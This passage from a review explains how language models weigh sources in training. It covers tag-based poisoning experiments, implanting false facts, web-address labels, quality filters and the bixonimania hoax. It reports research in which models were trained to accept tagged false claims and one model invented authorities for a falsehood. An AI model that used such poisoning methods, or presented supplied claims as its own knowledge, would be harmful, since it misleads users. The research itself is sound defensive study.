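The tags may have come to mean "is" and "isn't", so that in stage two the model learned that bgn is or isn't Darwin. Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this explanation insightful but insufficient, because nothing in training rewards the model for applying those meanings to questions about new aliases.

In another experiment, they skipped stage one and trained a model on definitions that used "is" and "is not" in place of the tags. The model internalised the "is" definitions better than the "is not" ones when asked for names, but not when asked about attributes such as the country where the person lived, so plain negation only sometimes made the model learn less from a definition.

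Another explanation, gradient alignment, concerns the training updates themselves. The gradient of an example is a list of numbers that shows how its penalty would change if each of the model's parameters increased slightly. In the simplest form of training, the model takes a small step of size η against the gradient of a definition. This changes its penalty on a related question by about:

change in the question's penalty ≈ −η × (definition's gradient · question's gradient)

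The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The total is large when the gradients are long and point in similar directions. The researchers measured both properties after stage one, before any training on the new definitions. Definitions with the reliable tag had longer gradients, which pointed in directions closer to those of their questions' gradients. A single update on "bgn is Darwin" should therefore do more to correct the answer about bgn's birth when the definition has the reliable tag.

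This shows where the effect arises, but not why stage one produces it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the cause is a known side effect of training in small batches, the groups of examples averaged over for each update. Small batches favour parameters for which different examples have similar gradients, and aligning the gradients of a reliable definition and its questions does less harm than doing the same for an unreliable one. If this is the cause, the effect should shrink as batches grow. It did, and it practically vanished when each batch contained nearly all the data, but the model also got worse at everything else, so the test is inconclusive.

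A third explanation is selective retrieval: the model might store both kinds of definition but learn to retrieve only the reliable ones when it answers. To test this, the researchers fitted a linear probe to predict which tag each stage-one alias had carried from the model's activations on questions about that alias. With the standard word order, the probe failed even though the model showed implicit meta-learning. The model therefore probably doesn't check a definition's tag before answering, although a linear probe could miss information stored in a more complicated form. The researchers still find it plausible that the model stores reliable definitions in a particular place in its weights and learns to retrieve only from there.

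Models can keep some record of how they learned a fact. *Fresh in memory* (2025), a later paper led by Krasheninnikov, found that a model's activations reveal the order in which it learned about different things. The signal survived long further training on a mixture of the data, even though it had no use there.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the tag result as an inference to the best explanation. If the answers agree with everything one source has said and contradict everything another has said, the model infers that the first is reliable and the second isn't. This description fits the simulation account but doesn't explain how training carries out the inference.

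### A tag that anyone can copy

The tag in this experiment is purely a claimed credential. Only its track record connects it to knowledge, and anyone can type it. In stage two, the definition of bgn as Darwin was arbitrary, and the model gave it more weight solely because of the six characters in front of it. Someone faking expertise could put the same characters in front of a made-up claim and would get the same benefit.

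Copying would eventually make the tag less reliable. If false statements under it became as common as true ones, its accuracy would fall to 50%, the level at which Pythia ignored it. But a model can learn to ignore the tag this way only if other training text contradicts the false statements, and pretenders can choose subjects on which such text is scarce. The results at 95% suggest that a mostly accurate tag can lead a model to accept false statements even when the training data contains evidence against them. Labels that are harder to forge, such as web addresses, reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

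"Reliable" in this experiment also means only that the definitions agreed with the questions and answers. If conspiracy theories were common enough in a model's training data, sources that repeated them would count as reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that models might be poisoned this way, and Krestnikov's results with consistent false rules make the warning more credible.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, set out to train a model to treat anything inside a particular tag as true. They fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B on documents about invented facts, each document preceded by its fact inside a tag called "facts". They then put new false facts in the tag and asked questions about them. The original model acted on such a fact without mentioning the tag in 9% of its responses. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts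 and 86% after training on 10,000.

This is a different kind of trust, since the claim is in the prompt and the model doesn't have to store it. The original model scored low partly because, when it went along with a tagged fact, it almost always told the user where the fact came from, which the researchers counted as a failure. So the training partly taught the model to present a supplied claim as its own knowledge. In one answer, the trained model invented supporting authorities and dismissed the true account as outdated. Still, it was easier to argue the trained model out of a false claim than a model fine-tuned only on documents about that claim.

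### Documents that warn they are false

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that models often fail to discount documents openly labeled as false, even though models can learn from experience to discount a meaningless tag.

Researchers implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Some claims were plausible, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Others were egregious, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

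In one variation, every document opened with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make language models "believe something false". In another, a longer warning also identified which parts were false. The researchers also tried telling the model to pretend the content was true.

| Addition to the training text | Plausible claims | Egregious claims |
|---|---|---|
| Short warning in documents | Little or no effect | Weaker belief |
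| Detailed warning in documents | Little or no effect | Weaker belief |
| Warning in training chats | No effect | Weaker belief |
| Instruction to pretend, in documents | Weaker belief on a demanding test | No belief |
| Instruction to pretend, in training chats | No belief | No belief |

(The demanding test gave the model full descriptions of the true and false versions and asked which was more likely to be right.)

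When asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the warnings. They either didn't use this ability during training or absorbed the claims anyway. The warnings helped only where a claim contradicted basic science or history, so knowledge of the subject seems to have protected the models more than the warnings did.

The tag experiment suggests a reason. Pythia had learned that definitions under the unreliable tag made other training text harder to predict. In Slocum and colleagues' data, the documents agreed with one another, so learning the false claim would help a model predict the next document even when the claim came with a warning. No experiment has yet tested this explanation directly, for example by first training a model on data in which warnings predict contradictions.

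Slocum and colleagues explain the success of the instruction to pretend differently. They think it activates a role-playing persona, which absorbs the training updates and leaves the model's normal truthful persona alone. This resembles inoculation prompting. Tan and colleagues found that an inoculating instruction worked better against hidden triggers in training data when it described the problem more specifically and accurately. Accuracy can't be enough, though, because Slocum and colleagues' detailed warning described the text accurately and still failed. Unlike the instruction to pretend, it didn't tell the model what role to play.

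With Krasheninnikov and colleagues' result in mind, Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all, but this hardly changed the strength of the implanted beliefs either. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the beliefs somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. The results may understate the effect of a famous name, because a name may add little when 40,000 documents already agree. It might matter more when sources disagree, as TechNews and BusinessNews did.

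The harm such documents do depends partly on whether the model acts on what it learned from them. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matching true ones. When asked directly, the models trained on false documents chose the false answer at least 95.8% of the time. But in a card game that depended on the same facts, false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Slocum and colleagues' models did apply implanted claims in related tasks, such as writing code, probably because their training documents were varied. Variety made little difference to direct answers but greatly improved performance on indirect ones.

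Correcting only the most obvious error in a false document may not be enough. Tian and Rizoiu also studied a misleading claim from Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Models trained on the misleading wording generated the claim that people had been arrested for arson, even when the training text gave the number as 24 instead of an inflated figure.

Journals warn readers when they retract a paper, but the notice often sits in a different document from the claims. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted papers. Without web access, the models said in 82% to 88% of cases that the paper had not been retracted. Even when they correctly identified a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason for it. They raised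 only 28 false alarms among 34,070 papers that had not been retracted, so a model's report of a retraction is informative, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the paper still stands. Thelwall didn't test whether the models repeated the papers' findings, but a model that has no record of a retraction can't use it to discount the claims.

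## Labelling or filtering training documents

Models often learn false claims from documents even when the text carries a warning, so a developer has reason to deal with doubtful text before training. One way to favour experts is to keep every document and attach a source label, text such as a web address that shows where it came from. The model still learns from people who only claim expertise, but the label gives it an extra clue for identifying them. Another way is to use a quality filter, a rule or classifier that decides which documents enter the training data. The model then sees fewer documents by people who only claim expertise, provided the filter can identify them.

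### Putting the web address back

Most pretraining text comes from web crawls, which record the address of every page, but developers usually train on the text alone. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) started every document with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" for the first 90% of training. The model could use this line to predict the text that followed, but it wasn't trained to predict the line itself. The researchers left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the finished model would also work on text without them. They call the method MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown".

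The final phase is essential. A model that saw addresses throughout training averaged 50.3% on ten benchmarks when the test questions had no address, compared with 55.7% for a model trained the ordinary way.

| Training method | Tokens | Average of ten benchmarks | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 160 billion | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary, on more strictly filtered text | 160 billion | 56.0% | 37.8% |
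| Ordinary, with more text | 240 billion | 56.7% | 37.8% |
| Addresses, then none | 160 billion | 56.7% | 38.5% |

All four models had 1.6 billion parameters. The labelled model performed as well as an ordinary one after training on a third less text. Stricter filtering helped less, but the text had already been filtered for quality, so there was less left to remove. Gao and colleagues also found gains from labelling in models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and on two other collections of web text. They trained each model only once.

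The TruthfulQA column is weak evidence that the labels helped the model tell experts from pretenders, although it looks like the most relevant column. The benchmark is small, so a gain of 3.3 points could be partly luck, and more text or stricter filtering produced most of the same gain. The labels made the model learn faster in general, but that doesn't show whether they made it any better at discounting unreliable writers.

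### Real, invented and scrambled addresses

The finished model still responded to a web address when the prompt included one. Gao and colleagues put two real addresses before test questions: boards.4chan.org, part of a message board known for offensive posts, and www.factmonster.com, a trivia site.

| Address before the question | Easy science | Hard science | Everyday knowledge | Elementary science facts |
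|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| 4chan | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

The same model answered the same questions each time, and its scores on everyday knowledge differed by 7.3 points between the two addresses. It could evidently answer some questions correctly that it got wrong under 4chan's address, much as the chess models played below their strength in games that looked weak.

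The address doesn't have to be real. The researchers made one up for each benchmark, such as www.factquizmaster.com, and the labelled model's average score rose from 56.7% to 57.2%, while the ordinary model's rose only from 55.7% to 55.8%. Starting a text with Wikipedia's address also made both models less likely to write something toxic, especially the labelled one.

A model can't learn the track record of a site that doesn't exist, so the effect of the site's address must come from the words in it. People who only claim expertise can exploit this, since anyone can register a name containing "facts" or "clinic". But a trivia site's address may help by suggesting the right format for a quiz rather than a reliable author, because trivia sites are full of short factual questions with short answers.

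In another test, Gao and colleagues replaced every address in the training data with its own random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0". The average was 56.7%, the same as with readable addresses. Two- or three-word topic descriptions written by another language model did nearly as well (56.6%), although producing them took about as much computing as training the model itself. So a label only needs to show which documents belong together to produce the training gain.

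Gao and colleagues say they don't know how the method works, but they suggest two possible explanations. The model may learn which groups are useful and give them priority, or the groups may simply help it organise what it learns, regardless of their quality. Only the first would amount to trusting some sources more than others. A scrambled address is much like the random tags in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, which did teach a model which source to rely on, but that effect was small and the training data was designed to reveal which tag was unreliable. A direct test would put invented claims under the addresses of good and bad sites during pretraining, then ask the model about them without any address. Gao and colleagues didn't run such a test.

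### Which labels help

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared three kinds of label on a model with 1.5 billion parameters: the full web address, a score for educational quality, and a category for the page's topic and format. They labelled 90% of the documents throughout training, with no separate final phase. With web addresses, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. The quality scores and categories did not speed up training.

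The gain appeared only when the test prompt included five worked examples. Without them, the model trained with addresses scored 46.9% and the ordinary one 46.7%. Adding quality scores to the addresses removed the gain. Fan and colleagues also tried MeCo and found no improvement over ordinary training, perhaps because they used different data, a different model and a different test suite. The evidence for MeCo's exact recipe therefore comes mostly from the original experiments, but two groups have found evidence that addresses help in general.

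These quality labels were very crude, so the result doesn't show that quality labels are useless. The training text had already passed a filter that removed every page scoring below 3 out of 5, so the label could only be 3, 4 or 5. A follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), used the same scores in steps of a tenth of a point. These finer scores worked about as well as addresses. Training with them on 60 billion tokens again matched ordinary training on 100 billion. Detailed topic descriptions needed 80 billion tokens to do the same. Using addresses and fine scores together was no better than using one of them, which suggests that they supply much of the same information.

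The follow-up also tried five blank tokens that were the same for every document and so carried no information about it. Even these helped a little (47.1% against 46.7%), and the network's attention to them varied with the quality of the text. A model seems able to work out a rough quality label of its own if it has tokens to store it in.

The comparison by Fan and colleagues, described earlier, also gives some evidence on whether the trivia site's address helped by indicating format or reliability. Putting a suitable label in front of the test questions improved the score of the model trained on topic and format categories by 0.8 points. A label giving the top quality score improved the score of the model trained on quality scores by 0.4 points. These differences are small, but labels describing the kind of page helped at least as much as labels describing its quality.

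### Labels can spare the model the work of inference

When a page has no label, a model has only the text to help it recognise a writer who falsely claims expertise. A model that always sees labels in training may get less practice at this. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this with artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*

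The researchers built each sentence in five steps, picking one of two sets of grammatical rules at each step. This gives 32 possible grammars, which stand in for hidden sources. A label revealed some or all of the five choices. In the labelled versions of the training data, half the sentences had the label and the other half had blanks in its place. They then gave each model the start of a new sentence, without a label, and measured how often it finished the sentence grammatically.

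| Choices revealed in training | 5-token start | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

After five tokens, the models with the fuller labels performed very poorly, but after 25 they did as well as the model without labels or better. Linear probes for the hidden grammar followed the same pattern. After five tokens, they did no better than guessing if the label had revealed three or five choices, but most of the gap had closed by 50 to 100 tokens.

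Higuchi and colleagues explain this with a version of the formula for hidden authors in which the label replaces the author. Without a label, a model has to infer the label from the text and then predict the next word as if that label were there. When a training document starts with its label, the model can skip the first step, so it gets a lot of practice at writing in a known grammar and much less at working out which grammar a text uses. A long text makes the grammar obvious, so the lack of practice at identifying it no longer matters and the model's output improves. This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that address labels helped only when the prompt was long.

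This explanation doesn't account for why, when tested without labels, all the models predicted the next token about equally well, even at the start of a sentence, where poor inference should have made the models trained with labels less accurate. The test may also be too strict for short prompts, since the model trained without labels scored zero when given only one token. The languages had just 32 grammars and their labels were always right, so the size of the effect may be different for web text.

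In *Beyond URLs*, the models trained with addresses were better at inferring who wrote a text. Fan and colleagues fitted probes to identify which of 13 journalists had written a Guardian article, and the probes worked better on these models than on the ordinary one. This is compatible with Higuchi and colleagues' result, because the probes used each article up to its hundredth token, and the gap in that result had mostly closed by that length.

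A user's question to a chatbot is often shorter than that and has no web address attached. MeCo's final phase trains the model on some unlabelled text, but Gao and colleagues didn't test short prompts separately or study what happens after post-training.

### Building a quality filter

Filtering is more common than labelling. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) documented one filter in unusual detail in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They started with FineWeb, a cleaned collection of 15 trillion tokens of web text. Running a large language model on every page would have cost too much, so they had Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, score a sample of 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and then trained a small model to predict those scores.

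The small model turns a page into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text, and computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. The researchers fitted the weights on 410,000 of the scored pages and tested the model on the other 50,000. It had an F1 score of 82% at identifying pages that deserved at least a 3, which measures agreement with Llama's scores because the researchers treated those as the truth.

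They then scored all of FineWeb, which took 6,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics chips, and kept the pages that scored 3 or more. The resulting dataset, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the original. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, while a model trained on the same number of tokens from unfiltered FineWeb scored 33%. On school science questions, the scores were 57% and 46%.

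These are large gains, and they explain why such filters are everywhere. They don't show that the filter prefers accurate pages. Llama's instructions awarded points for relevance to school subjects, for coherence, for a clear and consistent style, and for looking like a textbook chapter with exercises. No point depended on whether the page was right. The instructions also asked for grade-school level, because the researchers didn't want Llama to favour highly technical pages such as abstracts of research papers. A lucid school lesson on homeopathy could collect most of the points, and a difficult paper by a pharmacologist could lose some. (In practice the filter didn't drive out academic writing, since the model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted research papers better than the other one did.)

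The same instructions were still in use in October 2026. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) changed them only by adding the language of the page.

*Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French models, used a scoring prompt that listed accuracy alongside clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness. This may help little in practice, because the scoring model can judge accuracy only on subjects it has learned, and the small model that imitates it has learned much less. FineWeb-Edu's classifier has 110 million parameters and can process 512 tokens at a time, so it can easily detect good grammar but is unlikely to detect a wrong dose. *Gaperon* also raises the possibility that filters for educational text favour exam-style questions with worked solutions, because these resemble the benchmarks. Some of the gain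 on exams may come from that.

### Does the filter reward manner?

Many filters skip the scoring model and learn from examples. The developer picks a reference set of good text, such as Wikipedia, and trains a classifier to tell it from ordinary web pages. Researchers at Apple studied this kind in a paper first called *The Data-Quality Illusion*, now retitled: Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal classifier of this sort would give each page the score

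score = P(page | reference set) / (P(page | reference set) + P(page | ordinary web))

Suppose one kind of page makes up 10% of the reference set and 5% of the web, and another makes up 2% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web (invented figures). The first scores 10/15, or 0.67, and the second 2/2.1, or 0.95. The filter ranks the second kind higher, although it is much rarer in the reference set, because the score depends as much on how rare a kind of page is on the web as on how common it is in the reference set.

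Their experiments support this. As they made the filter stricter, models trained on the remaining pages usually did better on school science questions, but beyond some point the models got worse at predicting most of the reference sets the filter was meant to match. In another experiment, they used a filter to build a very large reference set from the web, then filtered again by comparison with that set and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the result scored 53.8%, while one trained directly on the reference set scored 50.1%. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that these filters help mainly by removing bad text.

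They also proposed a test of whether the score measures quality. If it does, training on high-scoring text should make a model better even at predicting low-scoring text. This mostly held when they made bad text by shuffling the words of good text, but not for pages ranked by the filter, and they think the score is closely related to similarity of style or subject. They never checked whether any page was correct, so this is indirect evidence about truth.

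Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) came closer in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* by instructing a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia and preserve the information. They then ran three educational filters on both versions.

| Mean score | FineWeb-Edu | NemoCurator Mixtral | NemoCurator Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pages | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
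| Rewritten pages | 1.49 | 1.60 | 1.59 |
| Rise | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

Between 5% and a little over 7% of the pages, depending on the filter, failed in their original form and passed after the rewrite. That is a sizeable share given that FineWeb-Edu kept less than 9% of FineWeb's tokens, though the comparison is rough because one figure counts pages and the other counts tokens. FineWeb-Edu's scores rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined.

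The filter is partly working as intended, since its instructions reward clear writing and a rewritten page may be easier to learn from. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students use the same instructions to rate 100 of the documents whose scores had changed most. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below the language model's, so part of the problem seems to lie in the scores that the filters learn to imitate. The rewriting may have introduced errors, and nobody checked the facts in either version. Still, rewriting is an easy way to improve a worthless page's chances of entering a training set.

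### Whose pages disappear

A filter that favours a certain writing style can also remove real experts who write differently. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) examined whose web pages filters remove. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used a classifier to extract how individual owners described themselves ("I am a designer, entrepreneur, and mother"), and ran ten filters on one other page from each site. Some filters tested for quality and others for whether the page was in English.

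The researchers looked at a strict filter that keeps only the top 10% of pages and a lenient one that removes only the bottom 10%. If occupation made no difference, every figure below would be about 10%.

| Reference text behind the filter | Kept by the strict version | Removed by the lenient version |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37%, historians 34% | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |
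| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers 43%, data scientists 35% | Home inspectors 31%, realtors 26% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents 32%, historians 30% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
| Wikipedia | Sopranos 33%, conductors 32% | Wedding planners 21%, dental assistants 20% |

The first row imitates the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3. It would remove a third of home inspectors' pages but only a tenth of pages overall, even though a home inspector probably knows more about damp walls than a historian does. Lucy and colleagues found that the filters select largely by topic, each favouring pages on the subjects its reference text covers. They also found that the filters gave slightly lower scores to pages from less prestigious occupations, a small but statistically clear effect. Individuals' pages did better than organisations' pages, which tended to be shorter and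 more repetitive.

These figures somewhat overstate the loss of knowledge, because many of the missing pages may be advertisements or property listings with little expertise in them. Lucy and colleagues also had no way to check the occupations people claimed, so the study provides only limited evidence about pretenders. However, a set of simple rules about length, repetition and common words removed 16% of hypnotherapists' pages and 17% of psychotherapists' pages. The similar rates are suggestive, because such rules can't distinguish two professions that write alike, even if one has sounder methods than the other.

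### What each method does to the mix

To compare the two methods, suppose that experts wrote 300 of 1,000 medical pages and imitators wrote the other 700. As in the earlier example with doctors' posts, 95% of the statements on expert pages are right, compared with 50% on imitators' pages. A filter that keeps 90% of the expert pages and 70% of the imitations leaves 270 expert pages and 490 imitations. This raises the experts' share from 30% to 35.5% (270/760).

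For the labels, suppose 200 of the expert pages and 50 of the imitations come from one well-run site, and the rest come from other sites. The last column gives the share of statements that are right, which is also how often a model would be right if it faithfully imitated that group of pages.

| Pages the model imitates | Expert pages | Imitations | Experts' share | Statements right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
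| All pages | 300 | 700 | 30% | 63.5% |
| Pages that pass the filter | 270 | 490 | 35.5% | 66% |
| The well-run site, no filter | 200 | 50 | 80% | 86% |
| Other sites, no filter | 100 | 650 | 13% | 56% |
| The well-run site, filtered | 180 | 35 | 84% | 88% |

The filter improves accuracy by 2.5 points but removes 30 expert pages. Labelling the documents doesn't improve accuracy by itself, because a model prompted without a label still imitates the whole mixture. With the right label in the prompt, the model can be far more accurate than it would be with the filter. This advantage depends on how unevenly experts are spread across sites and on whether the model has learned how the sites differ.

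A filter multiplies the odds that a page is by an expert by the ratio of the two keep rates, here 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. To get from 30% experts to 90%, a developer would need 13 such filters in a row, each independent of the others, and only 76 of the 300 expert pages would survive. Real filters are far from independent because they mostly rely on the same features of style and subject, so a second filter may change very little.

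### Skilled imitation

An average keep rate of 70% can hide a difference between crude and skilled imitations. Suppose half of the 700 imitations are crude and half are skilled, and the filter keeps 50% of the crude ones and 90% of the skilled ones, the same rate as for experts. That again leaves 175 + 315 = 490 imitations, but the skilled share rises from 50% to 64%.

In unfiltered text, a crude style is a sign that the writer is only pretending to be an expert, and a model could have learned this by trying to predict what different authors write. Filtering leaves fewer such examples to learn from, and a larger share of the remaining errors come from people who write like experts. A developer gets cleaner training text but shouldn't expect the model to become better at spotting a good impostor.

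Labels don't depend on how a text is written, so a skilled imitator gains nothing from prose alone. If the imitator runs a separate site and the rest of the training data contradicts it often enough, a model could in principle learn to discount that site. The random-tag experiment suggests that this can happen, and Gao and colleagues' first explanation of MeCo would require it. This approach fails for a new site with no record, for a false claim that nothing else in the data contradicts, and for an imitator who publishes on the same site as the experts.

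Developers can combine filtering and labelling. Gao and colleagues found that labelling helped on text that a classifier had already filtered, and Fan and colleagues found that it helped on FineWeb-Edu. It would be sensible to filter leniently, mainly to remove junk, and label the remaining text with its source. Some of the training text should stay unlabelled so that the model also learns to work without labels. Separate filtering thresholds for different subjects would keep more of the home inspectors' writing.

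Before relying on a filter to favour experts, a developer should also measure how often it keeps accurate pages and how often it keeps inaccurate ones, using pages whose accuracy is known. Wang and colleagues' matched sets of correct and subtly wrong advice would suit this test. If a filter keeps both sets equally often, the ratio of the two rates is 1 and the filter does not favour experts over skilled imitators, even if it improves benchmark scores. None of the filter studies above reports such a test.

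To judge how informative a web address is as a label for training documents, developers can check who is able to publish there. An address is most informative when someone responsible for the site reviews what appears on it. If a public archive accepts papers without checking their claims, a sound paper and a deliberately false one get the same label.

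## The invented disease bixonimania

In the spring of 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team posted two deliberately false papers to an archive of this kind. The papers described bixonimania, a disease the team had invented, in which blue light turns the eyelids pink. Chatbots soon described it as a real condition.

Osmanovic Thunström teaches students, mostly in medicine and psychology, how language models work, and had noticed that few of them knew where the training data comes from. She wanted an example she could trace from the first mention of a disease to a chatbot's answer. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explained how she made the disease look credible. She invented a university because universities rank highly as sources, invented a researcher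 because people count for more than companies, and spread the name over several sites. The team consulted physicians and patients beforehand to limit the harm.

### From a blog post to a medical journal

The name first appeared on 16 March 2024 in a post on the blogging site Medium, where the team also published a second post. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) went online on 26 April on a preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review. It describes a program that detects the disease from photographs of eyelids with 92% accuracy, and it gives the disease's prevalence as about 1 in 90,000. The server had received the paper on 15 April and approved it ten days later, so any check it made did not stop the hoax.

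*Bixonimania* (2024), which followed on 6 May, describes a randomised trial in which people sat under a special lamp for up to 12 hours a day. After four weeks, the pigmentation around their eyes had supposedly increased by 15%. Both papers list Lazljiv Izgubljenovic of Asteria Horizon University as first author, but neither he nor the university exists.

The team left plenty of warnings. In the results of the first paper, they called the accuracy impressive given that "this entire paper is made up". They thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise, and credited the funding to a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain from *The Simpsons*, "for its work in advanced trickery".

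Nature reported the experiment in April 2026. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats the chatbot answers Nature had collected from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of the questions named bixonimania, and others were about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

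When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, the chatbots first considered conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. A real disease that affected 1 in 90,000 people would belong about that far down the list. The chatbots' reasoning may have been sound, and the error came from the information they had.

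In November 2024 three dermatologists in India cited the second preprint about the disease in an article on dark circles under the eyes, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*. The journal retracted the article on 30 March 2026. On 10 April, three days after Nature's report, the preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* for "fabricated and non-authentic content". It had been online for 23 months. The server has taken down the first paper too.

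### Learned in training or found by search?

The hoax could have reached a chatbot's answers in two ways. A developer may have trained the model on the blog posts and preprints, which would have changed its weights. Or the chatbot may have searched the web while answering, and the software would have added the results to the prompt without changing the weights.

Accounts of the case tend to conflate training data with web search. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, attributes the false information to the chatbots' training data and the way they generate responses, and does not mention search. Osmanovic Thunström starts her explanation with Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages that many developers train on, but later adds that chatbots are connected to the internet and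 take in information in real time.

The chatbots' answers of April 2024 very probably came from search, judging by the dates. Developers stop collecting a model's pretraining data months before they release the model, because training and testing take that long. A chatbot that in April repeated details from a mid-March blog post, or from a preprint that had been online for at most four days, is very unlikely to have learned them in pretraining. Osmanovic Thunström also recalls noticing "immediately" that the chatbots had picked up her texts.

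The chatbots may have given some of these answers without drawing on any source. If a user asks about bixonimania by name, a model can answer as if the disease were real, just as GPT-3 answered nonsense questions. Copilot's remark could apply to almost any obscure disease. Gemini's is better evidence of a source because it names the cause that the team made up, though not if the user had already mentioned blue light. The best evidence comes from conversations in which the user described symptoms and the chatbot supplied the name, because no model would guess the word "bixonimania".

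Scientific American and Smithsonian magazine both date answers of that kind to 2025. By then developers could have trained new models on text from the spring of 2024, so either route could explain the answers. Two blog posts, two preprints and one journal article are very little text for a model to learn a disease from, but the word was unique, so no other text gave it a different meaning. NYU Langone summarises a study in *Nature Medicine* which found that even a tiny share of false medical text in training data makes a model's answers more likely to cause harm. The training route is therefore a real danger in general, but the study doesn't show that these five documents were enough, since even a tiny share of a modern training set is a great many pages.

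A fairly simple test could show whether a model learned about bixonimania in training or found it through search. Researchers would turn search off, describe the symptoms without naming the disease, and compare a model whose training data ended before March 2024 with a similar one whose data ended in 2025. If only the later model named bixonimania, it must have learned the name in training. Neither Scientific American nor Smithsonian magazine describes such a test. Newer models are unsuitable because the web now contains many articles explaining the hoax, but anyone with copies of open-weight models from 2025 could still run the test.

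The right fix depends on whether a model learned the claim in training or found it by search. Taking down a preprint removes it from future searches, apart from copies elsewhere, but does nothing to a model that has already trained on it. Filtering training data for quality doesn't change what a search returns. Warnings in the text probably also work differently in the two cases. Slocum and colleagues found that warnings did little to counter plausible claims during training, but that models easily spotted the warnings when asked about the documents. A chatbot that finds the whole paper by search is in the second situation, so it could use the admission in the text.

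### Why the warnings failed

A chatbot saw the admission only if its search returned enough of the paper. Anyone who read either paper in full would have learned that the disease was invented, but the clues were unevenly placed.

| Clue | Where it appears | What a reader needs in order to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Author's name means "lying loser" | Top of both papers | A translation tool |
| "r-BS design" | Title of the second paper | Some suspicion |
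| "Blue" light of 500–700 nanometres | Both abstracts | Knowing that this range runs from green to red |
| Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z | Abstract of the second paper | Knowing that the scale runs from I to VI |
| "this entire paper is made up" | Results of the first paper | Reading that far |
| "Fifty made-up individuals" | Methods of the second paper | Reading that far |
| The Sideshow Bob foundation | End of both papers | Reading to the end |

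The server's summary page for *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* shows the abstract, the authors and the dates. The author's name and the wavelengths are the only clues there that the paper is fake. A search tool that passed on all or part of this page would have given the model a normal-looking medical abstract without the jokes in the full paper.

The papers otherwise looked right, with abstracts, p-values, a section on limitations, and statements about ethical approval and informed consent. In the earlier example about doctors' posts, these features would count as tone, and they are almost equally common in real and fake papers. The content contained far stronger clues, but some required medical knowledge to notice, and one required training in statistics. Although the groups were supposedly assigned at random, the lamp group already rated the pinkness of their eyelids at 7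 out of 10 at the start of the trial, against 4 in the control group.

The reference lists made the subject look established. Three of the ten references in the first paper and three of the nine in the second have bixonimania in their titles. Several of these are dated before the team invented the disease, so those works cannot exist, and looking up any of them would have exposed the hoax. One is the team's own Medium page, which they marked "(Fictional Reference)".

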